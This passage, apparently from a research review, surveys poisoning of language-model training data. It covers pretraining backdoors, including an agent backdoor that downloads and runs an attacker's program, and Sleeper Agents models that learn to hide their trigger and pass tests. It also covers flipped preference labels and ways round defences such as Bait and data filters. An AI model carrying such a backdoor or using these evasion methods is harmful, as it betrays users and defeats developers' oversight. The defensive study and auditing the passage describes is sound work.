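| Writing gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, which may contain secrets | Yes | Above 1 billion parameters, leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Favouring one product or a false fact | No | Consistent bias on new questions |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |

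The gibberish backdoor was the strongest and still clearly worked when the poison made up only 0.001% of the corpus, or 1 million tokens. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote as coherently as clean ones.

The result for false beliefs is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to two prepared answers, for example that one brand of printer is better than another and that it is worse. Hilel and colleagues' experiment with user votes showed that a model can favour a falsehood in this kind of test and still rarely write it.

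The jailbreak backdoor failed, but when the trigger was in the prompt, the poisoned models often produced incoherent text, which the clean models did not do. Answering a harmful request coherently takes much more skill than writing gibberish, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the intended behaviour because they had trained on only about 5% of the text normally used for models of this design.

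### 250 documents

Poisoning 0.1% of a 260-billion-token corpus would take 260 million tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs more poison for a bigger model. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave the larger ones more text, as developers normally do. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger.

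One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the poisoning rate was

$$\frac{250\times1{,}680}{260\ \text{billion}}=\frac{420{,}000}{260\ \text{billion}}\approx0.00016\%$$

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training corpus of about 12 billion tokens. The backdoor was about equally strong in both models, although the larger one was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

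These figures are for models straight out of pretraining. Souly and colleagues did not put the 250-document models through SFT or preference training, so the figures don't show whether a finished chatbot would still have the backdoor.

They did test later training on a different backdoor, which made the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia switch from English to German. They fine-tuned the model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, a step they call simulated alignment. This brought the attack success rate almost to zero, whether or not the model had first learned to follow instructions. They also planted the same behaviour in GPT-3.5 Turbo through fine-tuning. There, 100 such examples cut the rate to below 30% but did not remove the backdoor completely.

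The simulated alignment stage used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) rather than preference training, and its examples taught the exact opposite of the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted couldn't choose examples that counter it so directly.

### A backdoor that runs commands

An agent is a model whose output a computer executes, for instance as terminal commands. The experiments in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* planted a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could replace that program at any time without changing the model again.

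The researchers pretrained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then turned them into agents with clean SFT, DPO and GRPO. One trigger was an odd string of symbols hidden in material the agent reads, and the other was an ordinary-looking kind of file path that could appear in a user's own request. The table gives the share of prompts on which the agent wrote the command after all the training.

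| Parameters | File path, any of 32 attempts | File path, single attempt | Odd string, any of 32 attempts | Odd string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 32-attempt measure suits an attacker who can wait, since a popular agent would encounter the trigger many times. For one user making one request, the single-attempt figures are more relevant. Together, the two measures also show that the backdoor's success rate varied between prompts. If every prompt had a 10.9% chance of success per attempt, about 97% of prompts would have at least one success in 32 attempts. The figure for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was 51.9%, so it must have written the command often on some prompts and almost never on others.

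SFT made the backdoor easier to trigger. With the file-path trigger, the largest model's 32-attempt rate rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after SFT, probably because SFT had taught the model the format in which agents receive requests. DPO and GRPO had very little effect on the backdoor. On ordinary shell tasks without the trigger, the agents wrote the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and their general ability matched that of clean models.

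The backdoor grew stronger with model size in every configuration, and the researchers expect large commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from three small models whose results varied a lot between runs. Results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file path ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs.

Documents that stated the planted rule in ordinary prose worked far better than imitation conversations, which reached only 3.2% in the largest model with the file-path trigger. The prose documents are also harder to filter out of web text, because they lack the recognisable format of a conversation. Graf and colleagues found a similar problem when they had a model rewrite web text, as some developers do to improve its quality. Rewriting removed planted gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false claims.

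This backdoor needed much more poisoned data than one that makes a model produce gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents, no model wrote the command. These documents were only about 200 tokens each, so 2,500 of them are a fairer comparison with the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' work. With 2,500, the models wrote the command on at most 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each.

### Sleeper Agents began at a later stage

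The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared and then misbehave, for example by writing code with security holes. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, reports that the backdoors persisted through SFT, RLHF and adversarial training (training on prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour). In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe in tests.

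Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors by fine-tuning models that had already finished pretraining. Zhang and colleagues consider this an important limitation because it took a large amount of malicious data at a stage that an outsider may not be able to reach. The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor that a model has learned thoroughly, but not that scattered web pages could plant one.

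Model size may matter too. Souly and colleagues note that the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors persisted best in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. The models that lost their jailbreak backdoor in Zhang and colleagues' experiment were small and had no scratchpad.

### Does preference training erase only what it practises?

Preference training may overwrite only the behaviours its data covers, which would explain Zhang and colleagues' results. Their safety data had many examples of declining harmful requests, which would counteract a jailbreak backdoor. It probably had few examples about repeating a prompt or writing random characters, so those backdoors would survive. This explanation is inferred from which backdoors lasted, and Zhang and colleagues did not test it. They also used the same safety data for SFT and DPO, so the effect may not be due to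 DPO.

Other results are consistent with the idea that clean DPO works better against a backdoor when its preference pairs relate to the backdoored behavior. Sanderson and colleagues suppressed a jailbreak backdoor with clean DPO on harmlessness pairs. In the agent experiment, DPO used about 9,400 safety pairs that had little to do with terminal commands, and the backdoor remained.

But the agents had practised terminal commands at other stages. Their SFT data contained about 68,000 examples of terminal use and coding help, and GRPO rewarded them for correct commands on 200 tasks. Zhang and colleagues' models lost their backdoor after practising refusals without the trigger, but these agents kept theirs after practising ordinary commands without the trigger, so this kind of practice is evidently not always enough to overwrite a backdoor.

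There is also evidence that further training can weaken a planted behaviour even when the training data doesn't exercise it. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then ran clean SFT on general chat and safety examples, which presumably contained little about how the companies compare. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the bias. The two largest, with 709 million and 1.3 billion, kept less than 15%.

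Souly and colleagues saw something similar with a jailbreak backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B. They put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, followed by harmless instructions with no refusals. After 100,000 of these, the attack success rate was close to zero.

Both of those experiments used SFT. *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a study of attacks on reasoning models, is a more direct test because it used DPO. The study planted an attack in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model through fine-tuning, then trained the model on 10,000 preference pairs about mathematics. The attack weakened but still succeeded more than half the time. The model's scores on standard tests also fell, so DPO may have disturbed what the model had learned more generally. *Thought-Transfer* suggests that the mathematical reasoning conflicted with the poisoned reasoning. If so, the preference training did exercise something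 relevant to the attack.

The jailbreak may also have failed because its trigger did little to help the models predict text during pretraining. Souly and colleagues observe that a model without safety training will normally continue a harmful request with harmful text anyway. The trigger would then make little difference to what comes next, and a model learns to use a word only if it helps with prediction. By contrast, random characters are completely different from ordinary text, so a trigger that precedes them is very informative. This is also an inference, but it would explain the failure without reference to DPO.

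A direct test would be to run DPO on two copies of the same poisoned model, one with the usual safety pairs and one with every pair about a harmful request removed. SFT would have to leave out refusals in both cases. If preference training overwrites only the behaviors its pairs cover, the jailbreak should survive only in the second copy. None of these papers includes that comparison.

### Count or share

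Souly and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters and their share of the data hardly does. They found this for SFT as well as pretraining. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, they fitted the attack success rate $s$ with

$$s=0.86\,n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $k$ is the number of poisoned examples. To reach 80%, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The developer's training settings can matter much more. For the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number needed for 80% rose from 20 to 90 when Souly and colleagues made each training step a sixteenth of the size.

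However, the clean data added to Llama's training consisted of harmless instructions. There were always as many refusals as poisoned examples, so half of the examples with harmful requests were poisoned however large the dataset became. The experiment shows that unrelated data does little to dilute a backdoor, but not what would happen if the developer added thousands of refusals.

Rando and Tramèr reached the opposite conclusion for PPO, from one comparison. Two passes with 3% of the pairs poisoned gave a weaker backdoor than one pass with 5%, although triggered prompts came up more often in training (about 2,550 times against 2,130).

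This comparison can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the data, because the dataset always had about 42,500 pairs and a higher share therefore meant a higher number. Training on 1,276 prompts twice is also different from training on 2,552 prompts once. The reward model in the 5% experiment had also learned from more poisoned pairs, so its scores were probably more thoroughly reversed.

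The reward-gap formula suggests that the trigger determines whether the number of poisoned pairs or their share of the data matters more. If the trigger is an invented word, adding honest pairs doesn't change the labels on the pairs that contain it, so the number should matter most for the reward model. If the trigger is a common word, or there is none, some of the added honest pairs will contradict the attacker's, so the share should matter. PPO complicates this because the policy also has to find the harmful answers itself.

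Hilel and colleagues' experiment with votes for false headlines comes closest to a test with feedback data. There too, unrelated examples did little to weaken the effect of the poisoned votes.

Adding clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction to the training data, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. With the dataset fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest when 30% of the lists were poisoned and vanished when all of them were.

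To see why this can happen, suppose the tendency to answer in German is $a\,t+b\,g$, where $t$ is 1 if the prompt asks for a list of numbers and $g$ is 1 if it mentions Michael. In the poisoned lists both are always 1, so the data determine only the sum $a+b$, and Clarke and colleagues suggest that training then puts most of the effect into $a$. The clean lists have $t=1$ and $g=0$ but no tendency towards German, which pushes $a$ to zero, so the whole effect must come from $b$. If a prompt mentions Michael but doesn't ask for a list of numbers, the tendency depends only on $b$.

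The result extended beyond number lists to examples of cheating on tasks, where clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers to prompts with the trigger from 6.7% to 15.7%. A preference dataset contains the same kind of contrast, between harmful prompts with the trigger and similar ones without it, so the honest pairs may help a reward model attach the reversed preference to the trigger. This is a guess, because Clarke and colleagues did not test preference training. Still, a developer who trains on a suspicious batch alone and sees nothing wrong should not be too reassured.

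Neither the count nor the share of poisoned examples predicts an attack's success by itself. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports that different sets of poisoned examples, equal in number and mixed with the same clean data, gave success rates from 3% to 80% in Llama 3 8B. In the agent experiment, 50,000 documents with the odd string gave success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in the small, medium and large models, where they made up about 0.07%, 0.025% and 0.01% of the data. Neither count nor share explains why the rate was highest in the medium model, though each rate comes from a single run.

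The poisoned share of the training data does seem to matter when the poison makes a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that a model's ability to predict clean text declines roughly as a power of the poisoned share. The poison they studied competes with all the clean text. They did not study backdoors, which compete with almost none of it when the trigger is unusual.

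Settling the question for preference data would require adding the same poisoned pairs to clean datasets of very different sizes and measuring the effect on both the reward model and the finished policy.

### The two stages side by side

The table compares these results with those of the attacks on preference data from earlier sections. The experiments used different models and measures, so the amounts of poison are only roughly comparable.

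| | Pretraining corpus | Preference stage |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Anyone who can publish or comment on the web | Raters, data suppliers and staff, and users if the company trains on their feedback |
| What the attacker controls | The planted text, but not whether it passes the filters | Labels, sometimes prompts, and less often answers |
| How much poison is needed | About 250 documents for gibberish; far more for running a command | About 4% to 5% of pairs if chosen at random; less if selected for DPO |
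| Which behaviours survived | Gibberish, prompt leaking, biased comparisons and a planted command, but not a jailbreak | Jailbreaks, longer answers, planted names and lower quality |
| What later training does | SFT, DPO and GRPO weaken some behaviours and leave others | There may be little left; a backdoor planted in DPO persisted through clean PPO |
| How developers can inspect the data | Automatic filters, since nobody can read billions of documents | People can read samples, but a false label can pass for a difference of taste |
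| What repair costs | Possibly pretraining again from scratch | Repeating the preference stage with clean labels |

An attacker's choice between the two would depend on the goal. An attacker can publish poisoned text on the web, but must then wait a long time and can't be sure that any particular model will be trained on it. Poisoning preference data gives more direct control over refusals and tone, and fewer later training stages could weaken the effect.

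Repairing a model takes far more compute when the pretraining corpus is poisoned than when the preference data is. In the agent experiment, pretraining the largest model took four and a half days on 16 Nvidia H200 chips, or about 1,730 chip-hours. DPO took 25 minutes on eight chips, or a little over three chip-hours. To fix poisoned preference pairs, the developer could go back to the SFT model and repeat DPO and GRPO in about 40 chip-hours. Repeating everything to fix a poisoned corpus would take more than 1,800.

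Developers might avoid that expense by training further on clean data, but this can leave a backdoor that later training revives. The cheaper repair works only if the developer kept a sound copy of the model from before the preference stage and knows which labels to replace. Paying people for honest new labels could easily cost more than the computing.

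## Checking preference data and reward models

Rejecting bad data takes less work than repairing a model that has already learned from it. Developers can use a signed fingerprint to confirm that nobody has changed a dataset since they approved it, but they still have to decide whether to approve it. Checks that can help range from reviewing how people collect the labels to testing the reward model that will score the policy's answers.

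### Rules for collecting labels

Rando and Tramèr's hypothetical rater is dangerous because the same person types the trigger and labels the answers. A developer can give these jobs to different people and assign the prompts at random. If 1% of the raters are working together, one of them will label only about 1% of the prompts the group writes, and honest raters will label the rest. If honest raters favour the safer answer 75% of the time, that answer's share of the labels on triggered prompts falls only to 74.5%. Pathmanathan and colleagues also stress protecting prompts from tampering, since their attacks without a trigger had to flip a quarter of the data.

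Duplicate labels help when one person must do both jobs. Suppose three raters label every pair, the majority decides, and one of the three is dishonest on every triggered prompt. The safer answer wins only if both honest raters choose it, which happens 56% of the time if they judge independently. The reward gap is 0.25 in favour of the safer answer, whereas a single dishonest rater labelling alone would have reversed it. With four honest raters and one dishonest rater, the gap is 1.04, close to the 1.10 that one honest rater would produce.

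Labelling every pair several times is expensive, so a developer might give only a tenth of the pairs to more than one rater and look for raters who often disagree with their colleagues. This would find careless raters but probably not an attacker who flips only a small share of the labels. A rater who labels 1,000 pairs honestly will disagree with a colleague on about 27 of the 100 duplicated pairs. If the rater flips 5% of the labels, the expected number of disagreements rises only to 29.

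A cap on each source's share of the data limits the damage from a malicious source that gets past screening. With a cap of 0.1% in Anthropic's harmlessness data, each rater could supply about 42 pairs. Supplying the 212 pairs that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward model would take five colluding raters, and supplying the roughly 2,100 that corrupted the policy would take 50. The cap has to cover data companies as well as individuals, because a dishonest company could spread its pairs over many invented names.

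To enforce these rules, the developer needs a record of who wrote each prompt, which model wrote the answers and who chose between them. The developer can also use this record to remove everything a dishonest rater supplied. Neither the rules nor the record helps when honest raters label answers that are already biased, as in Hahm and colleagues' experiment.

### Reading a random sample

Trusted staff can also read some of the pairs. If 0.5% of a dataset is poisoned, the probability that a random sample of 500 pairs contains at least one poisoned pair is

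$$1-(1-0.005)^{500}\approx 0.92$$

A reviewer who samples a poisoned pair still has to recognise it. The raters for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time. At that rate, a reviewer would disagree with about 135 of the 500 sampled labels even if every rater had been honest. The sample would contain two or three poisoned pairs on average, and their labels would look like the other disagreements.

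Collecting more data doesn't make this easier. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that disagreement will persist because people are subjective and the same rater may judge differently on another day. Yang and colleagues also mention systematic differences between raters, so someone whose labels look odd may simply have unusual tastes.

An invented trigger word is a better clue than the labels. There is a 71% chance that the sample contains at least two triggered prompts, and a reviewer who sees the same strange word twice can search the whole dataset for it. Relabelling 40 of the matching pairs would then be fairly conclusive, because the reviewer would expect to disagree with about 11 of the labels if they were genuine and about 29 if someone had flipped them.

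Searching for one repeated phrase works much less well when the trigger is an ordinary sentence. The trigger may also vary from prompt to prompt. *GREAT* (2025) studies backdoors based on the emotional character of the text, which are meant to respond even to triggers absent from training. The search could miss most of the poisoned pairs in such an attack.

### Test accuracy and filters for unusual data

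Developers usually test a new reward model on preference pairs they kept out of training. If those pairs are clean, none contains the trigger, so the test never activates the behaviour the attacker planted. Rando and Tramèr's poisoned reward models passed this kind of test easily.

Testing a reward model on pairs held out from the suspect dataset is no better. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, about 11 of 2,200 test pairs would contain the trigger, and the attacker would have flipped their labels too. A reward model that had learned the backdoor would agree with most of those labels, so the backdoor would slightly raise its measured accuracy.

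Another approach is to use a trained model to find and remove unusual pairs. Researchers developed most of these filters for image classifiers, and Pathmanathan and colleagues tried several on DPO models trained with 5% of the pairs poisoned. Spectral filters use a network's internal representation of each example, taken near the output. Poisoned examples often stand out in image classifiers along the direction in which these representations vary most, but they did not separate from the clean pairs at all in Mistral.

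They also grouped the pairs by gradient, meaning the direction in which each pair would change the model's parameters. In Llama 2, the poisoned pairs were scattered through the ordinary groups. A few groups consisted mostly of poisoned pairs, but each had only one to five pairs, so removing them would have made little difference.

Pathmanathan and colleagues explain that an image classifier amplifies the trigger in its last layers because the trigger strongly indicates which wrong category to choose. A language model's last layers have to help predict every word of an answer, which may be why the trigger stands out less there.

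Even the low-loss filter described earlier, which caught about 60% of the poisoned pairs chosen by margin, would probably not have prevented the backdoor. About 850 of the 2,127 poisoned pairs would remain, making up 2.2% of the filtered dataset, and flipping a selected 1% had been enough to seriously damage Mistral. The filter would also remove nearly 3,000 unpoisoned pairs. A developer would have little reason to try it, because the usual practice is to remove high-loss examples.

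### Looking inside a reward model

*SAFER* (Sparse Autoencoder For Enhanced Reward model) instead uses the meaning of a reward model's internal activity to judge the data. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild another model's internal activity from a large set of features, only a few of which can be active at once. Researchers use it because single features often correspond to ideas people can recognise, such as refusing a harmful request.

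The study trained reward models from the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, using about 102,000 preference pairs about safety. Its autoencoder had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. To find the ones relevant to safety, the researchers compared each feature's activity in chosen and rejected answers:

$$s_i=\frac{h_i^+-h_i^-}{h_i^++h_i^-+C}$$

Here $h_i^+$ is the total activity of feature $i$ over the chosen answers, and $h_i^-$ is its total over the rejected ones. The constant $C$, the average of $h_i^++h_i^-$ across the features, stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the relevance to safety, from 1 to 5, of the features with the largest positive or negative scores, and the researchers kept the 32 that received a 5. In a separate check on 500 random features, GPT-4o gave the same rating as people more than 80% of the time.

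The sign of a feature's score needs careful interpretation. The top-ranked feature responds to harmful or discriminatory material, yet its score of 0.59 means it was more active in the chosen answers. This may be because safe answers often mention the harm that the model is refusing to help with.

The researchers then gave each preference pair a safety score. For each answer, they added up the activity of features associated with chosen answers, subtracted the activity of those associated with rejected ones, and divided by the answer's length. The pair's score is the chosen answer's result minus the rejected answer's. They removed the lowest-scoring pairs to clean the dataset and flipped the highest-scoring pairs to corrupt it. The table gives the new reward models' accuracy on a standard safety test.

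| Change to the training pairs | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 94.9% |
| 4% removed at random | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| 4% removed by safety score | 94.2% | 96.5% |
| 0.5% flipped at random | 93.2% | 94.7% |
| 0.5% flipped by safety score | 83.1% | 86.9% |
| 5% flipped at random | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| 5% flipped by safety score | 71.8% | 75.1% |

The method was much better at corrupting the data than at cleaning it. Flipping about 510 pairs chosen by the method lowered the smaller model's score by 9 points, while the best cleaning raised it by 2. Accuracy on ordinary chat stayed at about 90% even when 5% of the pairs were flipped, so a general test would not have revealed the attack. Flipping the same number of pairs, chosen instead by reward gap, lowered chat accuracy to below 60%, which a developer would notice.

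The cleaning test used ordinary data, so the gain came from removing honest mistakes or unhelpful pairs. We don't know how well the method would find an attacker's flips. It should do well against an attacker who used the same scores to choose which pairs to flip. Swapping a pair's labels reverses the sign of its score, so the highest-scoring pairs would become the lowest and be removed first. Flips chosen at random would be harder to find, because many would have scores close to those of honest mistakes.

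Computing the scores with a reward model trained on a smaller, trusted dataset would be safer, because a trigger could distort the internal activity of a model trained on the suspect pairs. The 32 features also concern only safety, so they would be of little use against a preference for long answers or for one brand of fertiliser.

### Training that tolerates wrong labels

If the bad labels are impossible to find, a developer can choose a loss that reduces their effect. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of having been flipped, and that $\varepsilon$ is below one half. Their loss, rDPO, is

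$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon},\qquad \ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$$

where $m$ is the DPO margin. The ordinary DPO loss on the pair is $\ell(m)$, and $\ell(-m)$ is what the loss would be with the labels swapped.

To see why this works, take a pair whose correct label gives the loss $\ell(m)$. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the developer sees the correct label and uses the formula as written. With probability $\varepsilon$ the label is flipped, and $\ell(m)$ and $\ell(-m)$ trade places. In the average of the two cases, the terms in $\ell(-m)$ cancel, leaving

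$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\ell(m)=\ell(m)$$

So the average loss is the same as with no flipped labels, but training needs more data. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the bound on the policy's shortfall grows in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. With 40% of labels flipped, the factor is 5, so the developer would need 25 times as many pairs to get the same guarantee as with no flipped labels. Developers don't normally know the flip rate $\varepsilon$ and have to choose a value by trial.

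*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduces Dr.DPO, which needs no estimate of the flip rate. It multiplies each pair's effect on training by a weight proportional to $\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}$, with $\beta'$ set by the developer, so pairs that contradict what the policy has learned count for less. In the earlier basil example, DPO ended up giving the flipped pair about seven times as much influence as the honest one. Dr.DPO would give them equal influence at $\beta'=1$ and give the honest pair about seven times as much at $\beta'=0.5$.

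In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (October 2026) describe a method that guards against changes in the prompts, the mix of users and the labels. In their poisoning test, they used only the protection against wrong labels. It adds a penalty of $\rho m$ to the DPO loss whenever the margin $m$ is positive, which keeps the policy from growing more confident once the margin reaches $\ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, or 2.20 when $\rho=0.1$.

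Jian and Yang flipped 10% to 40% of the labels used to train Llama 3.2 1B and tested the model on clean pairs. Every method became less accurate as they flipped more labels. When they flipped pairs at random, rDPO did best, while TPO generally beat ordinary DPO and was competitive with Dr.DPO. When they flipped the pairs with the widest gap in reward, Dr.DPO did well at the lower rates, and TPO was the most accurate at the higher ones. They published these accuracies only as a chart.

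Relying on this ranking for a chatbot would be unwise. The preferred answers were short texts that expressed fear and, to a lesser extent, anger, which is very different from judging safety. Jian and Yang also chose each method's settings using clean pairs, which a developer with a suspect dataset may not have. For positive margins, TPO's penalty gives the same loss as conservative DPO, an older method they did not test.

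The methods ranked differently in another study. *CompassDPO* (2026) randomly flipped up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset and found that Dr.DPO was the strongest of the earlier methods, while rDPO's performance still dropped noticeably. Tolerating bad labels can also lower accuracy when the data is clean. In Jian and Yang's main experiment, which had no poisoning, Dr.DPO reached 84.2% with Llama 3.2 1B, compared with 88.8% for ordinary DPO.

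### When the flips share a trigger

A loss designed for random errors can make a backdoor stronger. Take a group of similar pairs in which a share $p$ of the labels favours the safer answer. The rDPO loss on this group is smallest at the margin

$$m=\ln\frac{p-\varepsilon}{1-p-\varepsilon}$$

provided that $p$ lies between $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, this is the reward-gap formula again. The table shows the result when honest raters favour the safer answer 75% of the time, an attacker flips 5% of all the labels, and the developer correctly sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.05.

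| Labels the attacker flips | Prompts | Labels favouring the safer answer | DPO margin | rDPO margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | All | 72.5% | 0.97 | 1.10 |
| All those with the trigger | Without the trigger | 75% | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| All those with the trigger | With the trigger | 25% | −1.10 | −1.25 |

When labels are flipped at random, rDPO restores the margin that honest labels would give. When the attacker uses a trigger, rDPO still assumes that 5% of the labels are wrong in every group, although none are wrong on ordinary prompts and all are wrong on triggered ones. On triggered prompts, it therefore treats the attacker's majority as slightly larger than it appears and pushes the policy further towards the harmful answer. To correct this, a developer would have to set a flip rate above one half for the triggered prompts alone, which would require already knowing the trigger.

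TPO would weaken the backdoor without reversing it. With $\rho=0.1$, the margins on ordinary and triggered prompts would shrink to 0.73 and −0.73. Dr.DPO's effect is harder to predict. Early in training, the policy learns from the honest pairs to prefer safe answers to harmful requests in general, so the triggered pairs will fit poorly and Dr.DPO will reduce their weight. If the policy learns the trigger anyway, those pairs will fit well and regain their full weight. Jian and Yang's experiment had no trigger, so we can't use it to judge which outcome is more likely.

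### Testing a reward function with known harmful answers

Sometimes the developer doesn't control the reward function. Some companies offer reinforcement learning as a service, in which the customer supplies the prompts and the scores and the company trains the model. Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Bait*, used one such service, Tinker, to train OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with a reward function that favoured harmful answers. On one set of harmful requests, the model's average harmfulness, rated by another AI model from 0 to 100, rose from 0.3 to 79.2. They estimated that such an attack could cost as little as $20.

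Their November 2026 defence, also called Bait, lets the company test the reward function without seeing its code. The company first trains a separate model to give openly harmful answers. During the customer's training run, it slips some of these among the policy's own answers and sends them all to be scored. By default, 6 of the 24 answers to a prompt are bait. The company then calculates

$$\delta=\text{average reward of the bait}-\text{average reward of the other answers}$$

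If $\delta$ is zero or more, it reverses the sign of every reward for that prompt, so training pushes the policy away from whatever the customer was rewarding. The policy never trains on the bait.

Huang and colleagues tested this on their own system, because Tinker doesn't let customers change how it generates answers. A fifth of the prompts were harmful and came with a harmful reward function. The rest came from a harmless task with legitimate rewards.

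| Innocent task | Harmfulness, no defence | Harmfulness, Bait | Task accuracy, no defence | Task accuracy, Bait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card arithmetic | 28.6 | 6.8 | 91.9% | 95.7% |
| Simulated housework | 59.4 | 14.5 | 50.1% | 49.1% |
| Simulated shopping | 61.1 | 22.0 | 62.0% | 61.1% |

Bait kept harmfulness at its pre-attack level on card arithmetic. It was less reliable on the other two tasks, where results also varied considerably over three runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points for shopping.

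In the card experiment, the bait defence missed fewer than 10% of the harmful groups of answers. At first it also wrongly flagged about 75% of the harmless ones, because a policy that can't yet do the task scores zero, as does the bait. These false alarms did no harm, since reversing scores that are all zero changes nothing, and they became rarer as the policy improved. The defence added about 4% to computing time and 47% to memory use.

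A customer who knows about Bait can try to avoid detection by giving low rewards to answers that look like bait. Huang and colleagues simulated a customer who set the highest rewards in each group to zero. This raised the share of missed groups to about 30%, but the model became no more harmful because the customer had also cancelled the rewards for some of the policy's own harmful answers. The protection was weaker with a single bait answer per group, where the same tactic raised harmfulness from 6.1 to 13.7.

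This customer could identify bait only by its high reward. A reward function that recognised the bait model's writing style might avoid the same mistake. Huang and colleagues leave other such attacks for future work. Bait would also fail to expose a reward for something subtler than open harm, such as praise for a particular company, unless the bait answers included it.

The main difficulty in using this idea on a reward model before training is that the reward may be conditional. A supplier's reward model might favour harmful answers only when the prompt contains a trigger. The developer could then test it with bait answers to thousands of ordinary harmful requests, and it would score them all low. A better test would use the prompts on which the policy will train, as Bait does, because the policy can learn a backdoor only if the reward model rewards it on those prompts. If 0.5% of them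 contain the trigger, checking 500 would turn up two or three suspicious results. The developer would have to distinguish these from the reward model's ordinary mistakes, so it would be worth checking every prompt and looking for what the suspicious ones have in common.

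## Auditing the finished model

Poisoned data can get past any check, so developers also examine the finished model. An alignment audit is a systematic search for hidden or altered goals in a model that appears to behave well. The simplest kind compares the new model with an earlier one the developer trusts.

### Before-and-after tests

The developer gives the old and new models the same fixed set of prompts and looks for differences. Suppose the old model fails 23 of 1,000 safety prompts and the new one fails 32. Because both models answered the same prompts, the developer can set aside the 20 that both failed, which leaves 3 that only the old model failed and 12 that only the new model failed. If the two were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3.5% of the time. If each model had instead answered its own 1,000 prompts, the gap between 23 and 32 failures could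 easily be chance.

When the preference stage is in doubt, it is hard to know which earlier model to trust as a baseline. The SFT model was not trained on the preference pairs, but preference training is supposed to change its behaviour, so comparing it with the finished model will turn up many harmless differences. The last released model behaves more like the new one, but the same suppliers may have provided its data.

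A perfect score also proves less than it seems to. If the model fails a share $p$ of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 random prompts is $(1-p)^{1000}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx0.003$$

After 1,000 test prompts without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the model fails on less than about 0.3% of prompts drawn in the same way. Suppose a trigger occurs in one in ten million of these prompts, and the model misbehaves every time it does. The failure rate is then 0.00001%, far below the limit, and the chance that the test includes the trigger is about one in 10,000. An attacker who knows the trigger can cause the misbehavior with one prompt, but the developer would need to test about 30 million for a 95% chance of including it.

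### Searching for the trigger

Developers could instead search for the trigger directly. Twelve teams tried this in a 2024 contest that Rando and colleagues organised with five poisoned Llama-2 models. For each model, the teams had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that, when added to any question, made the answer as harmful as possible. An unpoisoned reward model scored the answers. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so there are more than $10^{22}$ strings of just five tokens, too many to try them all.

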